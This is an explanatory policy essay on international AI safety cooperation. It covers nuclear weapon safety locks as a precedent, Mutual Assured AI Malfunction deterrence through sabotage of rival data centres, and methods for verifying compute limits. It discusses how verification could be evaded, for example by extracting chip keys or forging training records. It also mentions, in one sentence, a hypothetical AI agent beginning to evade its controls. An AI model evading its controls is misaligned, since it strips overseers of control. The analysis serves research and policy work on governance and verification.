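An accidental nuclear explosion, or one set off by a thief or a disobedient officer, could start a war no matter which country owned the weapon, so nuclear states have an interest in the safety of one another's weapons. One safeguard is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, after visitors from Washington saw armed allied aircraft guarded by a single American soldier with a rifle. Other devices keep a bomb from exploding in a crash or a fire, for example by breaking the firing circuit when it overheats.

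In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares American decisions about whether to share such techniques with the Soviet Union, China, Russia and Pakistan. He attributes the differences to the technology's complexity. Rivals can share a simple idea without much contact, but a complex device also requires practical knowledge that experts usually pass on by working together, which takes trust.

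The basic idea of the lock was easy to share. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet government would hear about them. Soviet engineers could learn from the speech that such a lock was possible and worth having, but not how to build the American version.

More advanced safety devices sit deep inside a warhead, and engineers need to know much about the warhead's design to fit them. The country providing help may reveal how its own weapons work, and the country receiving it may reveal weaknesses that an enemy could use. The transparency–security trade-off applies here too, except that both sides risk exposure even though neither is inspecting the other.

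Cooperation went furthest with Russia in the 1990s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the American and Russian governments both feared that someone would steal a weapon or that the army would lose control of one. Weapons scientists from the two countries visited each other's laboratories, and in December 1994 their governments agreed to exchange technical information on keeping warheads safe and secure. The United States also supplied equipment for moving warheads safely.

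An exchange between American and Chinese laboratories also began in 1994. It dealt mainly with less sensitive matters, such as guarding and accounting for nuclear material, and ended in 1999 after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States paid for training and security equipment for Pakistan but withheld the locks. Its lawyers worried that sharing them would break the rules against helping a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its weapons. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their bombs.

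Four cases are too few to separate the effect of complexity from the effect of politics. Russia in the 1990s was much friendlier to the United States than the Soviet Union had been, and it badly needed money. But McNaughton spoke less than two months after the Cuban missile crisis, so the Soviet case shows that friendship is not always necessary.

### Four kinds of AI safety

Distinguishing between types of public good helps show which AI safety measures rivals could share and who would have to pay for them.

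| Measure | Type of good | Who should pay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment research**, on making AI pursue the goals its designers intend | Best shot | Any capable country or company, preferably with others sharing the cost | Other developers must still use the results |
| **Incident warnings** | Best shot for a single warning, sum for a full record | Everyone, through a shared reporting system | Reports embarrass the sender and reveal its work |
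| **Model security**, such as protecting weights from theft | Weakest link among developers with similar models | Developers with good security should help those without | A rival's poor security is useful to spies |
| **Restraint** in building dangerous systems | Sum if each project adds some risk, weakest link if one could be fatal | Those who benefit from the restraint may have to compensate those who give up most | The last developer to stop may gain by continuing |

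Alignment research resembles the search for a vaccine, since one good method could protect everybody. But a vaccine recipe works in any competent laboratory, and an alignment method that works on one company's models may fail on another's. Sharing a method might therefore require engineers from rival companies to examine each other's systems, which is much more like installing a lock in another country's warhead than sharing a vaccine recipe. Tests for dangerous behaviour and general descriptions of failures would be easier to share.

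A single warning can be extremely valuable because others can look for the same fault before it harms them. A channel for AI incidents between the United States and China could carry such warnings in an emergency. A complete record of smaller failures depends on reports from every company, but those that report honestly may look less safe than those that report nothing. To protect honest companies, governments could require every company to report, or they could publish the reports without company names.

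A leading AI company gains little from securing its own model well if a thief can steal an equally capable one from a competitor, so it has some reason to help competitors improve their defences. Governments have mixed motives, however, because their intelligence agencies may want to steal rivals' models. They might agree to share defences against criminals, but many of those defences would also keep out spies.

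Restraint in AI differs from smallpox eradication because the last developer still building a forbidden system might gain a commanding lead, while the last country with smallpox suffered from the disease and had every reason to want it gone. An agreement on restraint has to overcome the temptation to seek that lead as well as the weakness of its least capable member, so aid alone will not be enough.

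### Does sharing safety help a rival compete?

Safety knowledge is often useful for other purposes. A method that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product and a better weapon. A country that shares the method may strengthen a competitor.

Even knowledge that only prevents accidents may lead a rival to take more risks. Pakistan was thought to store its warheads partly disassembled, and with reliable locks it might have been more willing to keep them assembled and ready to use. Similarly, armed forces that trust their AI systems more may give those systems more to do. If a new safeguard halves the risk from each system but the owner uses three times as many, the total risk rises by half.

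These are good reasons to choose carefully what to share, but they do not count equally against every measure. A report that a certain kind of AI agent has begun to evade its controls helps other developers look for the problem but does little to help them build a better agent, whereas a technique for training more obedient agents can make their agents both safer and more useful. The case for sharing also depends on what the rival would do without help. If it intends to deploy an unsafe system anyway, helping to make that system safer may be better for everyone, even if the help also makes it work better.

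The Soviet vaccine donations were easier to accept because they did not strengthen the American armed forces. The warhead exchanges with Russia carried more risk, but the two governments went ahead because they feared stolen or badly guarded weapons more than helping each other. Two governments would make a similar judgement about AI only if each believed that an accident in the other's laboratory was a serious danger to itself.

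### The part of a lead that nobody can share

A technological lead is valuable because others are behind, so a leader cannot share it without destroying it. Smallpox eradication did not raise this difficulty, because vaccinating people in India did not weaken either superpower's position. A government that cares mainly about being first in AI might therefore see little benefit to itself in a scheme for common safety.

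The objection is correct about the lead, but a scheme for common safety need not share the lead. If precautions also slow developers down, one of the ten developers in the example might lose 5 units' worth of its chance of being first by acting alone, in addition to the 3 units it already gives up. It would then lose 8 units in total for a reduction in risk worth only 0.8 to itself. If all ten slow down equally, their order does not change, so each gives up only 3 units, as before, and gains 8.6 from the lower risk. Developers can therefore avoid the extra loss from competition by taking precautions together.

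In practice the developers would not slow down equally. A developer that is behind may find the precautions harder to take on, and others may catch up with a leader that supplies the methods. A developer that secretly ignores the rules could move from last place to first. Developers can therefore gain from cooperation only if they can see that the others are slowing down too, or if the others have another reason not to race ahead.

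## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterrence by threat of sabotage

Fear of attack could stop a country from racing ahead in AI even if it had not agreed to any limits. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built *Superintelligence Strategy* around this idea. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, when the paper came out. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, a state that tries to get superintelligence for itself alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

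Hendrycks and his co-authors offer advice on how to keep threats of sabotage from ending in war, and deny that they are urging anyone to attack. They think powerful states will make these threats whatever strategists recommend. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt predicted that MAIM would become the "default regime".

### Why rivals would threaten sabotage

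MAIM assumes that a large lead in AI threatens rivals' survival, that rivals can see the lead coming, and that they can disrupt it.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Its rivals would be in danger whether it kept or lost control of its AI. The American lead is only a few months, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state could widen a short lead very quickly through "intelligence recursion", or fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their own successors.

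Rivals have a good chance of noticing such a project because it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as remarkably lax. Lax security also makes the projects easy to disrupt, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

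The most disputed point is whether a lead would be so dangerous. Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive even superintelligence, but governments act on what they believe. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the think tank IAPS, Oscar Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If MAIM's other two assumptions were equally likely and all three were independent, the chance that all three hold would be only 34 percent (0.7³). Delaney adds that the size of the gap matters more than who is first, because China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's.

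### The ladder of responses and the rest of the strategy

A worried state would begin with espionage and covert interference with a training run. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Each step shows the rival how alarmed the state is and gives both sides a chance to stop.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain this ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They propose putting large data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They also want governments to distinguish bids for dominance from ordinary AI services, which could continue undisturbed. Inspections, partly carried out by AI systems, could eventually supplement spying and sabotage.

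Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. The second, nonproliferation, is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into models. The third, competitiveness, includes making more chips in the United States in case a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply. A rival might find it hard to tell whether a country is competing vigorously or seeking dominance.

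*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a hands-off policy because it would leave dangerous AI uncontrolled, and a moratorium because nobody could enforce it. It also opposes a crash programme to give the United States a monopoly, because China would notice and respond. A US congressional commission recommended such a programme in 2024, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

### When would a lagging state strike?

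A state that is behind has reason to strike if the loss it expects from its rival's success is greater than the cost it expects from striking and being struck back:

pL > C

- **p** is the chance that the rival will gain dominance if nobody interferes.
- **L** is what the lagging state would then lose.
- **C** is the expected cost of striking, including any retaliation.

Let L = 100 and C = 30, and suppose for now that a strike always works. The lagging state strikes whenever it thinks p is above 30 percent.

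The lagging state has to estimate p from the outside, which is difficult. Suppose that ten of every 100 projects that look like this one are real bids for dominance and would succeed, while the other 90 are harmless. The state's intelligence service raises an alarm about 80 percent of the real bids and, by mistake, about 20 percent of the harmless projects.

| | Real bids (10) | Harmless projects (90) |
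|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 8 | 18 |
| **No alarm** | 2 | 72 |

After an alarm, the chance that the bid is real is 8 out of 26, or 31 percent. That is just above the threshold, so the state strikes in all 26 cases, and 18 of the strikes are needless. It also misses the two real bids that raised no alarm. These errors occur even though nobody in the example is reckless or stupid. If C were 35 instead of 30, the state would never strike and would miss all ten real bids.

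Better information would reduce both mistakes. If the service caught 95 percent of real bids and raised false alarms about 2 percent of harmless projects, needless strikes would fall from 18 to about two per 100 projects, and missed bids would fall from two per 100 projects to one per 200.

A leading state can also try to lower L by convincing rivals that it would not use its advantage to crush them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that such reassurance might prevent a war just by keeping rivals below the threshold for attack. In the first example, cutting L from 100 to 95 would stop every strike, including strikes on real bids, so the reassurance needs to be true.

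RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examined three scenarios and judged the absolute probability of war to be low. It found an attack more likely from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. MAIM, by contrast, mostly concerns attacks by the state that is behind.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons why leaders may think p is low and C is high. Without direct experience of superintelligence, leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and clear evidence that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might change leaders' minds. Clark (2025) points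 out in *Import AI 430* that this puts people who advise governments in an awkward position, because explaining how powerful AI could become may make an attack more likely.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **When a state acts** | After an attack, to retaliate | Before its rival has the capability |
| **What triggers the response** | A nuclear attack, which is unmistakable | A stage of AI research, which is hard to define and to see |
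| **What the response does** | Even one surviving weapon can destroy a city | Sabotage may fail or cause only a delay |

Nuclear deterrence works because each side's weapons can survive a first strike, so an attacker can be almost certain of devastating retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how much a state would have to gain from a successful first strike, V, before it was worth trying:

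V = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is a fixed loss the attacker suffers whether or not the strike succeeds. Let I = 1 and D = 100. If the strike has a 90 percent chance of success, the prize must be worth at least 12 or so to justify it. If the chance is 10 percent, the prize must be worth at least 910, which is more than any rational government would expect to win.

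In the same model, a race to AGI has no such protection. A state does not make itself safer by waiting, since its rival may cause the disaster anyway, so the size of the possible disaster does not affect the decision to deploy. MAIM can be seen as an attempt to add the missing penalty, though the penalty falls on the AI project rather than the whole country.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider many comparisons with MAD unhelpful. They say the parallel was meant for teaching and that MAIM more closely resembles American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM needs no retaliation, and sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody knows who did it. MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades, but they think MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

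This answers the complaint that MAIM fails to meet the conditions for MAD. It also loses much of MAD's appeal, because prevention requires a state to act on a guess. A nuclear power that retaliates only after an attack can't make the mistake in the example above.

### The critics and the reply

In March 2025, three RAND strategists published an early critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They doubted that either the United States or China could carry out the threat. Mazarr later summarised the problem in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

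Hendrycks and Khoja reply that AI projects are badly protected and that fixing this would take time and effort away from the race. The disagreement is partly about how much sabotage would be needed, since wrecking a whole industry might require hundreds of strikes but interrupting one training run might require only a few. But an interruption may not be enough if the developer can move the work to other data centres.

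The RAND critique also warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other almost to the point of paranoia and easily misreads what it sees. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold similarly argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the MAIM proposal assumes.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that any race to superintelligence would have these problems. They argue that governments would be frightened and poorly informed even without MAIM, and that MAIM at least adds agreed warnings and inspections. They are right that the race causes the fear. But a state that expects sabotage has an extra reason to hide its work, so the threat could leave its rivals less informed.

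Others object that MAIM has no clear red line. *Refining MAIM*, written by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for deterrence. These include that a rival cannot reach the forbidden result without crossing the line, and that others can monitor the line and communicate it clearly. Abecassis fears that intelligence recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond.

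Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years, that inspections would let states choose an earlier red line if necessary, and that a red line need not be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but rivals still seem reluctant to test the threshold.

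That example is weaker than it looks. Everyone would notice an attack that blacked out a country, and the only doubt is how the United States would respond. But rivals may not know whether a state has started a forbidden intelligence recursion. Rendall and colleagues note that AI agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. These agents could go from helping researchers to replacing them in many small steps, with no obvious moment for rivals to act.

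Even a clear and credible threat might not deter a rival. According to the RAND strategists, a state that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If sabotage has a 20 percent chance of failing, a state that carries on has that chance of success, while a state that stops has none. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence, because it can push a determined rival towards safer methods and make it spend money on protection. If the rival ignores every warning, others also learn how aggressive it is.

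The claim that a state loses about as much by stopping as by being sabotaged seems too strong. A state that stops short of superintelligence keeps its chips and data centres and can use them for ordinary AI, but an attack may destroy them. Deterrence therefore depends on rivals leaving ordinary AI alone, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

Rehman and colleagues also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this confuses self-defence with aggression, since a bid for total dominance is itself coercive and could be considered an act of war. Their reply is persuasive if a rival really is seeking dominance, but not if the rival's project is harmless and sets off one of the 18 false alarms.

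A last objection, raised by Peter Wildeford and Delaney and also by Abecassis, is that governments may not take superintelligence seriously enough to threaten anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that American security officials already know the arguments and that their Chinese counterparts are probably just as alert. Mazarr, however, says most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition, in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model, and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat.

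### Two strategies of resilience

Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. New discoveries will need testing and new goods will need factories, so many of the advantages will take years to have an effect. If so, there will be no single moment when one country can dominate or when another should obviously strike.

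Under Mazarr's plan, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would closely watch foreign AI progress and dangerous incidents, and keep investing so that it did not fall far behind. Most importantly, it would prepare to withstand attacks and accidents by dispersing and protecting its data centres, improving cybersecurity, and making sure essential services could keep working when damaged. He thinks this is closer to the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could win by striking first.

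Frelinger and Mueller also draw on the Cold War in their "AGI Rideout" strategy, which RAND published in April 2026. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race to AGI turns out, rather than to win the race or slow it. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the new AI-enabled forces a rival might use against it. This would lower L, the loss from a rival's success. In the arms race between states A and B, it would bring the value of a year's head start back from 20 towards 4.

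Neither strategy needs much cooperation from a rival. The United States could carry out AGI Rideout alone. The promise not to attack that Mazarr proposes would be more valuable if China made the same promise, but he admits there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem.

Mazarr wants the United States to hide parts of its AI industry and also to learn as much as possible about China's. If China hides its own in response, American intelligence will know less, and false alarms will become more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would invite panic, and they advise against protecting projects so strongly that the protection looks like a drastic escalation.

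*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would rely entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

Adding *s*, the chance that an attack works, to the inequality shows why. A state's expected gain from attacking becomes *psL* − *C*. Let *L* = 100, and suppose covert sabotage works 30 percent of the time with *C* = 5, while a missile attack works 90 percent of the time with *C* = 40. Covert sabotage is worth trying once *p* is above 17 percent, and missiles become the better choice only above 58 percent. If protection makes covert sabotage impossible, the state will choose missiles once *p* is above 44 percent. Dispersing the data centres as well, so that missiles work only half the time, raises that threshold to 80 percent. Resilience is therefore safest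 when it covers every kind of attack, and a country may go through a more dangerous period while it covers only some.

Protecting one's own country also does little to stop a rival from losing control of its AI, though it may limit the damage. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the risk of a rival losing control one of the main reasons to interfere with its project.

### Could the threat replace an agreement?

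The simplest version of MAIM needs no treaty. Each side spies on the other and prepares to sabotage it, and both hold back out of fear. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says something like this may happen by default, but that stability would require each side to be able to see and sabotage enough of the other's work. A third country may be unable to do either. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

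They present deterrence as a path towards agreement. Wary governments would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations, and the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to develop the means to do both. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, reaches a similar conclusion from the American side. If China threatens to attack American AI projects, the United States can keep racing and risk war, or negotiate a slowdown that binds both countries. He thinks conceding some AI development would be better than war. In the RAND game-theory model that predicted mutual sabotage, adding dangers that both countries share, such as misuse and loss of control, could also create conditions for cooperation.

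The threat of sabotage also makes an agreement harder to carry out. Stalin had reason to fear that atomic inspectors would find targets for American bombers. Similarly, a government that lets inspectors into its data centres might reveal how to sabotage them. In the Coe–Vaynman model, this threat could make a state accept less inspection, even as its rival needs more because intelligence recursion is hard to recognise.

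The threat of sabotage therefore works better as a reason to negotiate limits than as a replacement for them. It can make racing less attractive, but to avoid needless strikes, states would need better information than spying is likely to provide. Any agreement would also have to make it safer for states to comply than to defy it. One way would be to combine MAIM with Mazarr's promise of restraint, so that data centres open to inspection were protected from attack and only secret or forbidden projects risked sabotage.

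## Monitoring the computing power used to train AI

Inspectors who entered a data centre would need a specific rule to check. Daley, who drew lessons for AI from the test-ban dispute of 1963, builds his argument around an example in which the United States and China would each require companies to declare any training run above a set amount of compute before starting it. Both countries would forbid runs of that size that were undeclared or that monitors could not follow.

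Such a rule would warn each country of what the other was about to build, without limiting what AI can do. Daley thinks both countries might want that warning if they expect AI development to continue and doubt that a small lead would become a lasting monopoly. If a lead could be decisive, the country ahead would lose by giving warning and would have no reason to sign.

An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that rate, reaching a threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,000 chips working for 90 days. The Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, could finish such a run in about five weeks.

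### Finding and counting the chips

It is hard to hide 32,000 chips in one place, and the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises governments to track chips rather than search for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a large run need not use a large building. Advanced chips are easier to track because few factories make them.

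Given access, inspectors could start at once. They would visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to show that none were removed. They would add new chips to the count at the factory.

Chips could eventually report their own locations by answering signals from a server in a known place. The delay would show roughly how far away the chip was. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer that returns within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away. This method would reduce the need for visits, but it depends on a secret key inside each chip. Anyone who extracted the key could give a false location, so Scher and Thiergart think the chips would first need better protection against tampering.

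Any count of AI chips would be incomplete from the start, because some have been smuggled into China. The lowest estimate of the number smuggled through 2025 is 290,000 H100-equivalents, enough for nine simultaneous training runs at the threshold. Inspectors would also have to look well beyond the best-known companies, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025.

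### Checking what the chips did

The fullest plan for the rest of the process comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper also known as the "Six Layers" report. It divides verification into four questions:

1. Did the declared work happen as declared?
2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did the declared data centres do any other large-scale work?
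4. Does the country have large data centres that it has not declared?

A government that wanted to cheat would choose the method that inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90 percent of false records but only 30 percent of hidden data centres, the government would hide a data centre and have a 30 percent chance of being caught.

Inspectors would start with the data centres' own records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a log for AI companies that want to prove they have slowed down. Each entry lists the chip-hours a job used, the type of chip, who ran the job, and the model or data involved. The company sorts the jobs into categories, such as research and serving customers, and estimates how much of its hardware was idle. An outside auditor then checks the totals.

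Inspectors can use such a log to show that a data centre had too little spare computing power for a secret run. A site with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days available in 90 days. If inspectors can confirm how it used 7 million, only 2 million remain, less than the 2.9 million needed for a run at the threshold. However, an error of 15 percent in the confirmed figure would leave enough for such a run. Two sites with 2 million unexplained chip-days each could also have split a run between them, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained chip-days across the whole country.

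Inspectors could check the entries by repeating some of the training. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training. Inspectors would choose a saved copy at random, repeat the next short stretch of training with the declared code and data, and check that the result roughly matched the next saved copy. Suppose they divide a run into 10,000 stretches and repeat 100 of them. This uses 1 percent of the original compute, and if the records for 5 percent of the stretches are false, the sample has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of those stretches. However, a dishonest developer might construct false records that pass this test, and researchers have not yet fully solved that problem.

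Neither country would trust the other's computers to run the test. Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides protect. The inspecting country supplies and guards the chips so that it can rely on the results, while the inspected country controls what leaves the building to keep its model and data from leaking.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. Each layer uses a different kind of evidence and could in principle be used alone to answer all four questions, so a country that evaded one layer might still be caught by another.

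| Layer | How it would work | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features inside chips** | The chip runs only approved system software and signs a record of its work | Basic versions exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
| **Network taps** | Separate devices sample the data that passes between chips | Needs research, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
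| **Sensors** | Meters measure power use and other physical signs, which analysts compare with the declared work | Needs research, then production and installation |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Employees report violations confidentially | Could start soon |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon |
| **National intelligence** | Each state uses its own spies and electronic surveillance | Already exists |

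The chips themselves could provide the most precise evidence, because every other method infers their activity from outside. But researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' hardware. Many of these flaws cannot be fixed once a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Engineers could instead add taps and sensors designed purely for security to existing chips. These devices would have a larger margin of error, and monitoring closely might take millions of them.

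The methods that rely on people are ready first, though it is hard to say how well they would work. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If each person on a secret project of that size had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. With 20 people, it would be 18 percent. A government could choose a small, loyal team, and automation may make small teams more capable. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that AI systems increasingly help to build their own successors.

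Scher and Thiergart likewise concluded that most of the technical methods needed years of research. They were more hopeful about verification at short notice, because inspectors with extensive physical access can often do without the missing technology.

One of the more practical ideas is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas an answer to a user's question is usually a short piece of text. Inspectors could therefore let a group of 128 chips communicate freely but give it only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. The group could still serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors could check this limit without seeing any code, and engineers could build it with small changes to existing equipment.

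### When the records do not add up

A gap in the records may have an innocent cause, such as broken chips or new machines not yet switched on. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation and then investigate the site. If doubts remain, inspectors could demand closer checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips, or a partial penalty.

In Daley's example, a secretariat run jointly by the two countries would check the records against the chip inventory and request access when the records and inventory didn't match. The countries would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. Penalties could start with extra inspections and escalate to losing access to the other country's market.

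These steps must be quick. If records arrived once a month and inspectors needed two more weeks to enter a site, a data centre the size of Huawei's could finish a training run at the threshold before they got in, and the developer could have copied the model by then. Daley says that discovery at that stage provides "information, not a warning". He therefore wants the hardware to report during a run, with a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious result.

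### Is AI too hard to inspect?

In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe wrote that attempts to control AI would face "insurmountable challenges". They expected any difference between military and civilian AI to lie in the code, and inspectors who examined it could learn far more than whether a country was keeping an agreement. AI would therefore join biotechnology in what they called the "dead zone" for arms control.

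Large computing clusters are visible, unlike software. Daley ranks them somewhere between missile silos and biological laboratories in visibility. A limit on compute also avoids the question of purpose, as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan did. Inspectors would only have to decide whether someone had done a large training run without declaring it, not whether the model was military.

Physical measurements such as chip counts and power readings can indicate the size of a training run, but they cannot show what the model will do or how dangerous it will be. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently. AI has no comparable test that can detect a harmful outcome in advance.

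Even when a computing cluster is visible, monitoring it could expose secrets, because the same cluster may serve customers, analyse intelligence and support military programmes. A rival could learn how quickly the country can assemble computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites matter to national security.

Vaynman and Volpe's conclusion is therefore convincing for a ban on military AI but too strong for a rule about very large training runs. They suggest restricting how states use AI rather than what AI they possess, for example by forbidding certain kinds of attack. Such rules need much less inspection, but other states can respond to a violation only after the harm has happened, which is a serious weakness if the harm could be catastrophic.

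### How one solution creates another problem

Daley argues that better instruments can make an agreement harder, because the problems of verification make each other worse.

A country that fears spying may limit what inspectors can see, which makes its rival less sure that the country is complying. AI can help inspectors find patterns in the data they still receive, but it also helps them discover things the agreement does not cover. Regular reports of chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns might show how reliable the country's computers are. An intelligence agency could also store the data until it had better AI to analyse them. The inspected country has to allow for these risks, so it restricts access further.

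Domestic opponents of an agreement can then point to any remaining uncertainty and demand stricter verification, as they did in the test-ban talks. Stricter verification requires more access, which revives the original fear of spying.

In the Coe–Vaynman model, the first part of this cycle reduces how much inspection a country will accept, and the second increases how much its rival demands. Two countries that could initially have agreed on a deal may therefore become unable to, even if neither has cheated.

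Daley rightly presents this cycle as a possible danger, not an inevitable one. The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory improved monitoring and made agreement easier, because inspectors used it to answer one narrow question. The cycle is most likely when new instruments collect more information than the rule requires.

### Separating proof from secrets

Daley's main remedy, "filterability", follows from this. A monitoring system should separate the proof of compliance from everything else. The inspected country should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on, rather than having to trust inspectors to ignore what they see.

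A trusted cluster could apply this idea by releasing only a yes or a no. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so a year of weekly answers would carry at most 52 bits, too few to steal a large model, whose weights take up trillions. But if the question were whether a large run was under way, the answers would still reveal when the country trained its models. Daley therefore wants testers to measure what a rival could learn by combining many answers with other sources. He cites research that reduced such leakage in six limited tasks, but in August 2026 he still called it conjecture whether a full system could withstand a hostile state.

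An inspection of an AI company shows how conclusions can be published separately from confidential evidence. In the autumn of 2026, the independent evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR kept the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers who trust METR can still learn a good deal. A rival government would need an inspector it trusted as much, and there is no obvious candidate for the United States and China.

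Daley's other proposal is to test possible methods of cheating before opponents can use them as arguments against a treaty. Experts would measure how well each method worked under conditions agreed in advance, and others would repeat the tests independently. They could keep the methods secret and publish the conclusions with a range of uncertainty. Scientists from many countries did similar groundwork for the comprehensive nuclear test ban of 1996, but it took them two decades. Daley wants much shorter rounds of testing for AI, perhaps starting unofficially. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it, because some information will always leak and governments will still disagree about how much doubt to accept.

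### The falling cost of a powerful model

Limits on training compute are based on the assumption that a dangerous model needs a large training run. Better training methods steadily reduce the compute needed, so even perfect monitoring could be of limited use.

If training becomes six times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a cap of 10²⁴ operations will allow a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ × 6*ᵗ* operations today. That number reaches 10²⁶ when 6*ᵗ* = 100, or after about two and a half years.

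Governments could keep lowering the threshold to compensate. The table shows how a threshold of 10²⁶ would fall at the same rate of progress.

| Years from now | Threshold with the same effect as 10²⁶ today | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

Newer, faster chips would further reduce the figures in the last column. Baker and colleagues designed their system for work that uses thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary users. In this example, the threshold falls below that scale within two years. Inspectors would then have to enter many more businesses and universities, and errors in their measurements would matter more.

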